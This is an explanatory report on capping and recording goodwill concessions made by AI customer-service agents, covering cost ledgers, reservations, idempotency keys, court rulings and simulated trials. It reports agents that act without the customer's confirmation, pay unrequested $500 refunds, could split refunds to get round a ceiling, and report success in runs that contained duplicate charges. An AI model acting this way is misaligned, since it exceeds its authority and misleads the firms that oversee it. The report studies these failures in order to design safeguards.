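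A common rule of thumb for the number of customers needed in each of two equal groups is

16 × σ² / d²

where d is the difference the firm wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much customers vary. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. Suppose the contribution from the shop's customers over six months has a standard deviation of $60, and the shop wants to detect a $5 difference. It needs 16 × 3,600 / 25, or 2,304 customers in each group. If 200 eligible complaints come in each month, the test takes 23 months, plus six months to follow the last customers. Detecting a $10 difference takes a quarter as many people, and adjusting for what each customer spent before the complaint can reduce the number further.

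### Favours that have no invoice

Some goodwill gestures don't involve a price cut, a credit or a shipment. A shop can estimate the cost of some of these and set a limit on others, but it can only count the rest.

| Favour | How to treat it | What the ledger should record |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Count | Each apology and any promise it contains |
| Priority service | Bound | The place given up and a limit per day |
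| Waived fee | Cost | The fee, unless the customer would not have paid it |
| Waived deadline | Cost or bound | The refund less the value of the returned goods |
| Price promise at renewal | Cost | The expected discount over the whole term |
| Precedent | Count | Repeat requests and mentions of earlier favours |

An apology doesn't need a dollar entry in the ledger, but it can still do harm. Uber riders who got an apology that promised improvement but included no coupon took about 1% fewer rides over 84 days than riders who got no message. The shop could limit how often its agent apologises to a customer for the same problem, and have a person call after the second apology.

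Priority service can delay other customers. Suppose a repair team is fully booked three days out of four. If the agent moves a customer to today and today is full, another customer has to move to tomorrow, and so on until the team reaches a day with a free slot. On average, one favour delays three appointments. If the shop gives a credit that costs it $15 for each delayed appointment, the favour costs $45. The shop may not know how busy the team will be, but it can limit the cost by allowing only two priority repairs a week.

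The cost of waiving a rule varies more. If the agent waives a $12 restocking fee that the customer would have paid, the cost is $12. If it accepts the return of an $80 jacket on day 31 of a 30-day return period and the shop can resell the jacket for $50, the cost is $30. The most that return could cost is the $80 refund plus any return shipping. But if the agent skips an identity check, the loss could be everything in the customer's account, so the agent shouldn't be able to waive a rule like that, whatever its budget.

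The cost of setting a precedent is the hardest to estimate. A customer who gets a credit for a parcel one day late may expect the same next time, and she may tell her friends. The shop can measure part of this by randomly choosing who gets a first credit and counting later complaints and requests, much as Uber tested second and third apologies. It can't easily measure the effect of customers telling one another. If customers in the group without credits hear about them, feel cheated and spend less, the comparison makes the credits look more profitable than they are.

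### What a price promise costs

To keep a departing subscriber, an agent might promise $5 a month off for 24 months. If she stays for the whole period, the discount adds up to $120. But some subscribers will leave earlier, and the firm then stops paying. With monthly churn of 3%, everyone gets the discount in the first month, 97% are left to get it in the second, 97% of those in the third, and so on. The expected cost is

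5 × (1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97²³) = 5 × (1 − 0.97²⁴) / 0.03 = $86.43

By the twelfth month the average discount falls to $3.58 per original subscriber, and by the last month to $2.48. Discounting later payments at 10% a year would lower the total to about $80. The shop could list the promise at $86.43, or at $120 until it has reliable churn figures for customers who receive such promises.

The program should count the whole amount when the agent makes the offer, as the US government does with its loans. The whole amount exceeds a $25 cap, whereas counting only the current month's $5 would leave $20 for other concessions. A firm that wants its agent to make such promises therefore needs a higher cap for renewal cases or a person to approve them.

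The promise may also persuade people to stay, as intended. Suppose it reduces monthly churn from 3% to 2% on a plan that contributes $20 a month at full price. The average subscriber then stays for 19.2 of the 24 months instead of 17.3, and the extra months bring in $38.50. But the discount now costs $96.06 per subscriber, more than before, because more people remain to receive it. After two years the firm is $57.56 worse off per subscriber.

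But it also has more subscribers left, 61.6% of the original group instead of 48.1%. If they go back to paying full price and leave at 3% a month, each has a lifetime value of 20 / 0.03, or $667, which is the contribution the firm can expect over the rest of the relationship. The additional subscribers are worth about $90 per original subscriber, which turns the loss on the promise into a profit of about $32. That profit depends on the assumption about what subscribers do after the discount ends. Uber's experiment, for comparison, followed riders for 84 days.

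### Should expected revenue count against the budget?

A firm could count concessions against the cap at their net cost, which is the cost minus the extra contribution it expects them to bring in. The argument for this is that a cap on gross cost blocks some concessions that would pay for themselves. Suppose a customer is worth $200 over the next year if she stays, there is a 30% chance that a late order will make her leave, and a $30 concession would cut that chance to 10%. The concession would bring in an expected $40 (0.2 × $200), so the firm would gain $10 on average. Under a $25 cap on gross cost, the agent couldn't offer it.

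Marketing researchers already use this logic to plan campaigns. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* presents a method that ranks customers by how much an offer would change churn and later cash flow, after subtracting the cost of the offer. A firm that has such estimates from experiments wastes money if it ignores them.

The objection is that an agent that estimates the benefit itself can justify any concession. It can fit the $30 concession under the $25 cap by estimating that the customer's chance of leaving will fall by only 2.5 percentage points. If it estimates 15 points, the concession appears to be free. If it estimates 25 points, the net cost is −$20, which would add $20 to the agent's budget and let it give away more.

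Most of the information for the estimate would also come from the customer. A customer who writes that she spends $2,000 a year with the shop and is about to cancel has supplied both the value of her business and the risk of losing it. Stories like this often persuaded Anthropic's Seymour Cash, and a formula would have made them more convincing by turning them into numbers.

Even an agent that estimates honestly will tend to overvalue the concessions it picks. Suppose five concessions would each break even, and the agent's estimates of their net benefit have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of $10. If it always picks the concession that looks best, that one will appear to earn about $11.60 on average, although it earns nothing. This error grows as the agent compares more options. The cost also appears in this month's accounts, while any benefit may take a year to arrive.

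A reasonable compromise is to charge the gross cost to the cap and let people use measured benefits when they reset it. The agent can't then enlarge its own budget with a forecast, but the firm still learns from what customers do. To get the measurements, the shop could randomly assign complaints to different caps while paying every owed remedy in full. Suppose the results after six months, with later contribution measured before subtracting the concessions, are these:

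| Cap | Average cost of concessions | Later contribution, compared with the $15 cap |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $11 | – |
| $25 | $18 | $9 more |
| $35 | $23 | $12 more |

Raising the cap from $15 to $25 costs $7 and brings in $9, so it is worth doing. Raising it to $35 costs another $5 but brings in only $3, so the managers would keep the $25 cap. If they used a measure like Uber's net spending, which already excludes what coupons paid for, they would have to avoid subtracting the coupons twice.

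With this approach, the agent still turns down some good offers, such as the $30 concession that would have earned $40. It can pass such cases to a person, who may approve them from a separate allowance and record the reason. The approach is also slow because a test needs many complaints, and a small shop may never have enough. Such a shop would do better to choose a cap it can afford and try cheaper gestures first, since a $1.80 discount at Via did about as well as a $5 credit.

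Some firms may also want to include the measured benefit in the cost table, for instance by listing a $5 coupon at $3 because it brings in $2 of later contribution. This is safer than letting the agent estimate the benefit, because a persuasive customer can't change the figure. But the figure should apply only in the circumstances the firm tested. At Uber, a figure based on the first apology with a coupon would have been wrong by the third, which reduced spending.

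## How the ledger records offers and holds the cap

Even with accurate prices, the shop can stay within its cap only if it knows before each offer how much it has already committed. The concession ledger has to provide that total while other conversations are changing it.

### What an entry contains

Suppose the agent offers a $30 store credit to a customer whose order came late. The entry could look like this:

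| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 20418 | Recognising a repeated request |
| Case | 5521 | Cap per case |
| Customer | 8837 | Cap per customer, across cases |
| Type | Store credit | Sub-limits |
| Face value | $30.00 | What the shop owes the customer |
| Cost | $19.20 | What counts toward the caps |
| Cost table version | 7 | Checking the cost later |
| Reason | Arrived four days late | Checking the decision later |
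| Approver | Program | Finding out who allowed it |
| State | Offered | Whether the amount is free for other customers |

The shop needs to record both the credit's $30 face value and its $19.20 cost, because it will owe the customer $30 of goods whatever the credit costs. The version number lets an auditor judge an old decision by the costs listed when it was made. If the shop later learns that customers spend nearly all their credits and raises the listed cost to $23.64, this entry stays at $19.20 under version 7. The reason for the credit should come from the order record, since a customer can easily make one up.

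As the offer proceeds, the entry moves through several states:

| State | What has happened | Counts toward the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has asked to make the offer | $0 |
| Reserved | The program has found room and set the amount aside | $19.20 |
| Offered | The message has gone to the customer | $19.20 |
| Accepted | The customer has agreed | $19.20 |
| Settled | The shop has entered the actual or final estimated cost | That cost |
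| Expired | The customer has let the offer or the credit lapse | $0 |
| Reversed | The shop has cancelled the credit before the customer spent any of it | $0 |

An entry can skip states. If the customer ignores the offer, the entry goes from offered to expired, and the $19.20 becomes available for someone else. The software should add a dated line at each change instead of overwriting the last one, so the shop can work out what it had committed at any past moment.

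The agent shouldn't decide on its own that a customer has accepted. In airline tests in *Concordat*, simulated customers avoided confirming a change and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent running on GPT-4.1 went ahead without the required yes in 13 of 50 tasks. It never did so when software hid the tools for making changes until the customer said yes. But the software only looked for the word "yes", so it would have accepted "yes, but not that one". A button under the offer is a safer way to record acceptance.

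### What a check on one request leaves out

An agent with a limit of $30 per credit can issue ten credits, for a total of $300. Each request passes because the limit applies to each one separately, and the tenth request includes no record of the previous nine.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) contrasts a maximum per transfer, which a program can check from the request itself, with a limit on a team's spending over 24 hours, which depends on a record that keeps changing. An aggregate cap depends on such a record, as do many refund rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that sends refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A request may name the customer's PayPal account, but only the order record shows that she paid by credit card. In the paper's tests, Claude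 Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal even though its instructions included the rule.

Developers sometimes look up the current total and attach it to the request. This works as long as only one conversation is spending money. If two are spending at once, the total may be out of date by the time the program acts on it.

### Two conversations and the last $30

The shop has spent $1,970 of its $2,000 daily budget. Two customers write in at the same moment, and the agent tries to make each an offer that costs $25. In each conversation, the program reads the ledger, finds $30 left and allows the offer. Both checks are correct when the program makes them, but together the two offers cost $50.

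| Step | Left if the program only checks | Left if it also reserves |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation asks for $25 | $30 | $5 |
| Second conversation asks for $25 | $30, so the offer passes | $5, so the offer fails |
| First customer accepts | $5 | $5 |
| Second customer accepts | −$20 | No offer to accept |

The overspending grows with the number of conversations. If n of them each make an offer that costs c while the budget has r left, the shop can overspend by

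n × c − r

which is $470 for twenty conversations. A reservation prevents this because the program checks the balance and deducts the amount in a single step that no other conversation can interrupt.

Peng tested this with 256 competing requests on a budget that had room for 50. Programs that checked the budget first and deducted later let through about 80 requests on average. Every version that locked the budget from the check through the deduction let through exactly 50. The test used scripted requests to a database, with no language model involved, so it shows how the error arises but not how often a shop would encounter it.

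A lock makes other requests wait. When each request took at least 10 milliseconds, Peng's system handled about 53 requests a second with a single lock over everything and 86 with a separate lock for each budget. A shop that makes a few hundred offers a day can use the single lock, which is simpler.

This kind of overspending has already happened with developers' computing budgets. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports in which AI agents spent more on computing than their owners intended. One user reported losing about $2,150. Khan chose the 21 projects studied partly because they had such reports, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. Many of the cases began with an agent that kept retrying, and others with several agents that drew on one budget.

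Khan reproduced the problem with three agents that shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checked the balance, made a call that cost 23 units and then recorded the cost. In each of the 30 trials, they spent a total of 69 units. When the program locked the balance and reserved an amount before each call, they never exceeded the cap. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how agents can overspend but not how often they do.

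Khan's method reserves a high estimate before each call and refuses the call if the estimate doesn't fit under the cap. After the call, it replaces the estimate with the charge that the computing provider reports and releases the rest. Khan compared it with five existing setups, all of which went over the cap in all 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and two added up the cost only after each call. A shop that updated its ledger at the end of each conversation would make the same mistake as those two.

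The gap between checking the balance and paying is much longer when a person has to approve the offer. Peng made some requests wait for approval while others competed for the same budget. When the program reserved nothing and checked the balance again after approval, the competing requests had already used the money, and every approved request failed. Every approved request succeeded when the program reserved the money first. The shop's program should set the amount aside before it asks a manager, or the manager may approve a credit that the shop can no longer afford.

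### How much to set aside

The shop can reserve the $30 credit at its listed cost of $19.20 or at its face value, which is the most it can cost. A new shop may prefer to reserve the face value until it knows more. But $30 exceeds the $25 cap per case, so the shop would count the listed cost against that cap and reserve the face value against the daily budget.

Settlement then lowers the amount. The shop usually assumes that each dollar of credit a customer spends costs it 80 cents. If she spends $20 and lets the other $10 lapse, the entry settles at $16. If she spends all $30, it settles at $24, and if she spends nothing, it expires at zero.

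Holding each credit's full $30 face value for 90 days would leave much of the budget unused. A daily budget of $2,000 would cover only 66 credits, which would eventually cost about $1,267, and the shop would refuse other customers it could have afforded to help. If the shop instead settles each credit at its estimated cost of $19.20 as soon as it issues the credit, $10.80 becomes available again the same day, and the budget covers 104 credits. When a credit is used or expires, the shop records the actual amount and uses it to correct the next version of the cost table.

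Reserving too much can also block calls that the cap has room for, as happened with Khan's agents. The program held 31 units for each call that cost 23, so under the cap of 60 it allowed only one of the three calls, although two would have fitted. In a small live test with a cap of five cents, it refused 18 of 40 tasks and left almost a fifth of the money unspent.

Khan's budgets all cover the cost of running an agent, so applying the method to concessions is an inference. The arithmetic is the same, but a provider usually reports what a call cost as soon as the call finishes, while a shop may wait months to find out what a credit cost.

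### When the payment system doesn't answer

The customer accepts the $30 credit, and the program sends the payment system a request to issue it but gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the reply may have been lost, or the request may still be on its way. If the program sends the request again, the customer may end up with $60 in credit while the ledger shows $30.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied such failures in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, whose tasks included charging customers, sending emails and opening support tickets. When an agent could look up at once whether the action had gone through, the strongest models repeated it by mistake in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs, because they looked, found nothing and tried again. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained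 a duplicate, so the shop can't rely on its agent to notice one.

Li proved that checking whether a request took effect before repeating it can't always prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. An agent that always finishes its task must at some point repeat a request that never arrived. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't tell it from one that never arrived, so it will repeat the delayed request too.

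The solution is to give each request a unique number, called an idempotency key. The payment system carries out the first request with that number and returns the original result for any repeat. When every action in Li's tests accepted such a number, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the number out of its first attempt or changed it on the retry. Ordinary software should therefore attach the number, rather than the agent. When a program did this in Li's tests, the share of runs with every action done exactly once rose to 99%.

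*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes these numbers from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. If a customer had two late parcels on the same day and a shop's agent gave $10 for each without naming the order, both credits could get the same number, and the payment system could block the second as a repeat. A retry by a different agent would get a new number and could pay the customer twice. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognises a repeated number for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later could also pay again. The shop can avoid these problems by using the ledger's entry number and having the payment system store it for as long as anyone might retry.

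Until the shop knows what happened, it should assume that the credit went through. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this rule in a system that runs AI agents. It distinguishes a check that sets nothing aside, and can only reject an action too large for the budget, from a reservation that survives a crash. The system releases a reservation if it is certain that the action never started. If the action may have started, the system doesn't repeat it blindly, and it counts the full reserved amount as spent unless it has a better measurement. The shop should likewise keep the entry at the reserved amount while a person or a program looks up number 20418 in the payment system.

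Agent libOS limits resources such as tool calls, data and processor time, not payments to customers. In its tests, none of 119 operations went ahead without authority, but the tests covered the whole system and didn't measure what the reservations contributed. The design is a reasonable model for a concession ledger, but it doesn't show that one would work.

### Splitting the budget between agents

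Firms often divide customer service among several agents. A complaints agent with $25 for a case might pass $10 to a delivery agent and keep $15. *Concordat* handles such transfers and doesn't let an agent with a limited budget give another agent an unlimited one. Because of an early fault in the software, the complaints agent could have transferred −$10 and ended up with $35. *Concordat* can't calculate dollar costs, so a store credit would count against the budget only if the firm's application reported its cost.

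Splitting also leaves amounts too small to use. In one version of Khan's experiment, the program divided the 60 units equally among three agents. Each got 20 units but needed to reserve 31, so none could make a call. If the shop split $25 equally among three agents, each could offer only the $5.50 trial month from the list. The shop would do better to let all three reserve from one balance, which requires a ledger they can all reach.

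### Checking the facts behind a concession

A ledger's total can be accurate even if the agent shouldn't have given some of the concessions in it. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a separate record of facts the agent has looked up, such as an order's status and how the customer paid. Before the agent issues a refund or makes another change, software compares the request with those facts. In a simulated online shop, for example, the software checked that the order belonged to the customer and, for returns, that it had been delivered. The record changes only when the agent reads the firm's systems again, so the agent can't update it by claiming that a refund has gone through.

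In one airline test, a passenger wanted to cancel a ticket for a full refund. Failing that, she wanted a voucher for the full value, then for half, then for at least 10% with fees waived. The software blocked the cancellation because the record showed a basic economy ticket without insurance, booked more than 24 hours earlier. It kept no running total of money, so it couldn't have added the value of a voucher to the value of a waived fee.

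Uddin and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service tasks in four industries. With three models, the average success rate rose by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points. In telecommunications, however, all three did worse on a single attempt, and one fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. Most of the remaining failures across the four industries were actions that the agent should have taken but didn't. A check like this can stop an unjustified refund but can't make the agent pay one that the firm owes. Some airline agents also gave in to persistent customers and made changes that the policy forbids.

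For the shop, this kind of check would support the reason field. A credit for late delivery would pass only if the order record showed a late delivery. The check doesn't limit the total, so the shop still needs the reservation.

### Why the promise comes first

An agent's statement can make a firm owe money long before the firm pays anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer named Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even if he had already travelled. Another page on the website gave the correct policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36, applied and received no refund.

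Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision came 15 months after the chatbot made the statement in November 2022, and a ledger that recorded only payments would have had no entry for it during that time.

Air Canada also tried to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said he hadn't accepted it, the airline had no evidence that he had, and the tribunal refused the deduction. This is a practical reason to record "offered" and "accepted" as separate states.

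The decision doesn't mean that a firm must honour every credit its agent mentions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless and that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot when he bought the tickets. A customer who is told about a $30 credit after her parcel arrives late may not have spent anything because of what she was told, so she would need a different legal argument.

A German court has since held a medical practice responsible for its chatbot's statements under a different law, in a case about misleading advertising rather than a promised concession. According to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, the chatbot falsely described two doctors as specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in May 2026 that the practice would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct information. The ruling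 wasn't final as of June 2026.

Blocking the payment doesn't necessarily prevent a dispute. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small British business whose chatbot negotiated with a customer for an hour and then gave him a code for 80% off. The shop's system rejected the code, so he paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from a Reddit post, so its details are uncertain. Hinojosa argues that firms should be bound in such cases if they have led customers to believe that the chatbot can make the offer.

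The program should therefore create the ledger entry before the customer sees the offer:

1. The agent asks to offer a $30 credit.
2. The program checks the caps, reserves the amount and returns the entry number.
3. The messaging software takes the amount and expiry date from the entry, sends the offer and marks the entry as offered.
4. The program issues the credit after the customer accepts.

If the program can't determine whether the message was sent, it should keep the reservation, because the customer may already have read the offer. The messaging software can hold back any message that mentions a credit, discount or refund unless there is a matching ledger entry or an approved remedy that the customer is owed. This check will miss vague promises such as "we'll make this right", so someone has to look for those in the conversations.

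Each offer also needs a deadline, because an unanswered offer keeps its money reserved. Twenty such offers of $25 would hold $500, a quarter of the daily budget. The message has to state the deadline. Otherwise, a customer who accepts three days later may reasonably expect the credit, even though the program has already released the money.

### What agent platforms document

Salesforce's training page *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters* shows how to build an Agentforce agent for a resort. The agent gives a $500 credit to Platinum customers and $250 to Gold customers. After it issues one credit, the software hides that action, so even a very persuasive customer can't get a second credit in the same session.

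The limit resets with each new session, so a Platinum customer who starts five sessions could collect $2,500. Salesforce points out this weakness and advises firms to check whether the customer has already received a credit during the same stay. Even then, if the agent could also upgrade a room or waive a fee, the filter wouldn't add those costs to the credit.

Other software keeps running totals of what agents cost. Peng describes a cost limit for each agent in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and budgets per session or per user per day in Omnigent, another tool for controlling agents. As Peng describes them, neither tool keeps a combined total of discounts, credits and upgrades.

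Peng also tested both tools on a scripted purchasing task in which each order had to fit a daily cost limit, a team budget and the available stock. Microsoft's toolkit kept every user within the daily cost limit, but on average 12.6 of the 71.6 orders it completed relied on outdated information about the team budget or stock. With Omnigent, 41.4 of 107.6 orders did. Peng's own system completed 70.6 orders, all valid. Peng notes that the result depends on how a firm connects such a tool to its other systems, so these figures apply to the configurations tested.

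A shop that wants an aggregate cap on one of these platforms would probably have to build its own ledger and reserve the amount of each concession there before granting it, including concessions made by people. If a manager issues a $50 credit from the shop's admin screen and the ledger doesn't record it, the agent will go on to offer money that the shop has already given away.

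## What simulated trials of AI agents show

A ledger can keep an agent within its cap, but the agent can still offer the wrong amount to the wrong customer. Researchers usually study this in simulations, where one language model plays the agent, another plays the customer and often a third grades the conversation. No published trial seems to have compared an agent without a cap, one with a discount cap and one with an aggregate cap. Existing trials cover parts of that comparison, such as how much agents offer without a limit and what they do just below one.

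### Goodwill and fairness in ServiceBench

Ng and colleagues built ServiceBench from customers' public complaints to companies such as Delta, Walmart and Uber on the social network X. Its 2,500 scenarios cover 184 kinds of complaint in five industries. The simulated customer knows the whole story, which averages about 290 words, while the agent starts with a short summary and the company's record. The customer opens with a brief complaint, then reveals more depending on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts the outcome or gives up.

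GPT-5 then scores the agent from 1 to 5 on three kinds of fairness: how it treated the customer, how clear and credible its process was, and whether the outcome suited the harm. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, extracts the amount of goodwill from the conversation. The table shows the results averaged over the five industries.

| Agent | Fairness score | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill offered |
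|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | 89% | $41 |
| GPT-5 | 3.58 | 96% | $48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | 89% | $58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 78% | $44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.75 | 58% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | 76% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | 57% | $39 |

The agents that offered more did not consistently handle complaints better. Qwen3-32B offered the most and scored well below the two highest-scoring agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly outscored GPT-5 with 15.2% less goodwill, by Ng and colleagues' calculation, although GPT-5's customers accepted the outcome more often. Llama 3.3 offered a third as much as GPT-4o mini, but its customers accepted far more often.

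The order of the top two models is unstable. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customer instead of GPT-5, GPT-5 offered less than the other model, $36 compared with $44. When four different models graded the same conversations, all four put GPT-5 slightly ahead. The finding that Qwen3-32B is the most generous is firmer, since it offered the most with either simulated customer and again when the researchers repeated the test five times with 100 of the scenarios.

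### What the goodwill figures count

The agents' instructions allowed up to $200 of goodwill per case and set separate limits on refunds and compensation, but they didn't limit the total, and no software enforced the limits. In one conversation, a customer had paid $399 for an airport lounge membership that she couldn't use on her trip. Qwen3-32B offered her a $50 credit, then $200, then $300, which exceeded the $200 limit, and finally went back to $200. She refused and said she would dispute the charge with her bank.

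That conversation counts as $300 of goodwill, even though the customer accepted none of it, because the rule for extracting amounts takes the highest figure the agent offered. The averages therefore measure offers rather than spending. They also leave out refunds and compensation. The hotel guest who got a $169 refund and a $100 credit adds only $100 to the total, so an agent could appear to give away less by replacing credits with larger refunds. Project Vend's counts may reflect a shift of that kind.

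The agents did not routinely offer the full $200 they were allowed, since even Qwen3-32B averaged less than a third of it. Most models also offered more for worse failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered about $36 for mild complaints and $58 for severe ones. But the agents had instructions to start with the lowest reasonable amount, and a warning that graders would look for the minimum necessary remedy. An agent told only that it may give up to $200 might behave differently.

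### Offers that come before the facts

Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer on its first turn in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant facts. GPT-4o mini did so in 63%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to offer later. It made 31% of its first offers on turn one and 48% on turn two, and it made no offer in 12% of conversations.

Ng and colleagues see early offers as a shortcut to closing the complaint. An early offer is hard to withdraw because the customer treats it as the starting point for the next request. If the ledger requires a reason from the order record for every credit, the agent has to find out what happened before offering one.

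Helping an agent understand a complaint might improve the conversation without saving money. When Ng and colleagues gave agents the customer's full story at the start, scores rose on all three fairness measures, but the average amount of goodwill also rose moderately. A written procedure for handling complaints had a better balance of effects. It raised GPT-5's score from 3.45 to 3.92 while reducing its average goodwill from $53.80 to $52.58. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 2.98 to 3.40, and its average goodwill rose from $71.47 to $74.84.

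Training made a larger difference to cost. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 5,125 replies from good conversations. Then they trained it on 1,018 pairs of replies in which they had marked the better one. They chose pairs that targeted the weaknesses they had found in other agents.

| Qwen3-8B | Fairness score | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill offered |
|---|---|---|---|
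| Before training | 2.95 | 79% | $86.25 |
| After training on good replies | 3.47 | 91% | $51.05 |
| After training on pairs as well | 3.58 | 96% | $44.59 |

Goodwill spending fell by 48% while quality rose, so a firm may be able to cut its costs without a tighter cap. But the result could be overstated. The researchers chose the good conversations partly by their fairness scores, so the model may have learned to produce what the grader scores highly. They also didn't count refunds, so it is unclear whether total spending fell as much as goodwill spending.

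Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, built a budget into an AI agent's training. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the agent to handle food delivery complaints from simulated customers. They rewarded the agent for satisfying customers and penalized it for costly actions such as paying compensation. After each training step, the software compared the average cost with the budget and adjusted the penalty, raising it when the cost was over budget. They report that the agent outperformed leading commercial models and agents trained by other methods, both at resolving problems and at controlling costs.

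This is the closest any of these trials comes to a concession budget. Unlike an aggregate cap, it holds down the average over many conversations, so one customer could still receive far too much if others received little. It also works only through what the model has learned. Once the agent is in use, no program adds up its spending or blocks the next payment.

### Customers who don't leave

All these results depend on simulated customers behaving like real ones. In ServiceBench, people with experience in service industries rated the realism of 200 conversations at 4.12 out of 5 on average. A firm can conclude from this that the simulated customers sound plausible, but not that a real person would accept the same $50.

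*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) put a language model in the customer's place at matching points in 374 real sales conversations. The model almost perfectly imitated customers who went on to buy. Customers who didn't buy had resisted at 25.1% of those points, but the model playing them resisted at only 13.5% and spent nearly twice as much of the conversation weighing up the purchase. If simulated complainers behave similarly, they will stay and negotiate when real customers would have left, and a small offer will look more effective than it is.

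ServiceBench customers gave up in 48% of GPT-4o mini's retail conversations, the highest rate for any agent in any industry. Still, a firm should use simulations to find agents that overspend or break rules, and rely on field trials with real customers to decide how much goodwill is worth paying for.

### What agents do below a $500 ceiling

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* includes a $1,200 refund test in which the right response was to pay nothing and refer the case. The test shows what a $500 limit on each refund can and can't do. The paper's authors work for Skilder, whose access software the test simulates.

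No refund above $500 went through in 60 trials, ten with each of six models. But only one agent tried to exceed that ceiling, so the trials mainly show how agents behave within it. In nine trials, seven with Qwen 3.5 and two with Ministral 3, the agent paid the customer $500 that she had not agreed to accept in place of the $1,200. The ceiling did not stop any of these payments, which totaled $4,500, because each was within the limit. In three other trials, the agent paid nothing but failed to pass the case on properly. The agents handled the remaining 48 trials correctly.

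Some agents seem to have treated the limit as a suggested amount. In a version of the test with no enforced ceiling, a support agent paid an unrequested $500 in six of 60 trials. Four of those six trials used Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models in the test. The $500 figure presumably came from the agent's instructions.

An agent could also get around the ceiling by splitting the $1,200 into refunds of $500, $500 and $200. A $500 cap on the total paid per case would allow only the first refund.

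The same paper tested a rule about the order of concessions. After a service outage, the agent had to open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declined, it could offer a 50% service credit. It could refund up to $500 only if the customer declined both. When agents had only the written policy, they paid a refund too early in 5, 9 or 18 of 30 trials, depending on how they reached their tools. When software also enforced the order, no agent did so. In one of the two enforced setups, however, six of 30 trials still failed, some because the agent didn't recover after the software blocked it.

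A firm could use such a ladder inside an aggregate cap so that the agent tries cheaper concessions first. The trials also exposed a problem for any ledger. In the simplest version, where the agent only had to make the first offer, models failed mainly by describing the extension to the customer without calling the tool that records it, which left the firm with no record of the offer. If the messaging software writes the offer from the ledger entry, the agent can't make an offer without recording it.

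### Discounts and payment terms in one margin

In sales between businesses, a buyer who can't get a larger discount often asks for more time to pay. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built an assistant that converts both requests into a single number, the seller's margin. Two language models judge the uncertain cases and write to customers, while ordinary code does the arithmetic and enforces the pricing rules.

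Let P be the list price, d the discount, u the cost of the product, r the yearly interest rate and t the number of days the buyer has to pay. The price after the discount is

p = P × (1 − d)

The cost of waiting for the money is

f = p × r × t / 365

and the margin is

m = (p − u − f) / p

A product with a list price of $100 costs the seller $80. A 5% discount lowers the price to $95 and the margin to 15.8%. If the buyer also gets 90 days to pay and the seller's cost of capital is 6% a year, the delay costs the seller 95 × 0.06 × 90 / 365, or $1.41, and the margin falls to 14.3%. The seller has given up $6.41 in total, but only $5 of that would count toward a discount cap.

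Liu and Du set a target margin of 15%, so here the payment terms alone push the quote below target. They also send a quote to a manager if its margin is under 5% or its discount is over 8%, whatever the models recommend. Discounts and longer payment terms both reduce the margin, so the 5% limit means that a seller who gives more time to pay can offer less of a discount. If the product costs $88, the seller can take 7.4% off for a buyer who pays at once, but only 5.9% off for one who pays after 90 days.

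The researchers tested the assistant on 1,512 decisions in 500 simulated negotiations. The hard limits sent 643 decisions, or 42.5%, to a manager. The assistant settled 574 on its own and left 295 to the salesperson because it wasn't confident enough. On the decisions it settled, it was right 89.4% of the time, the same as a program that only followed the pricing rules. It never committed to a quote whose margin was already under 5%, but cost increases the next day pushed 15 of its commitments below that floor, compared with 26 for the rules-only program.

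The assistant achieved this by asking the manager more often. Among the 869 decisions that broke no hard limit, it referred 90 to the manager unnecessarily, and it still missed 15 of the 49 quotes that later proved too cheap. Liu and Du didn't measure how much of the manager's time this took. The costs and orders came from public datasets and a supply-chain game, not from a firm's own sales.

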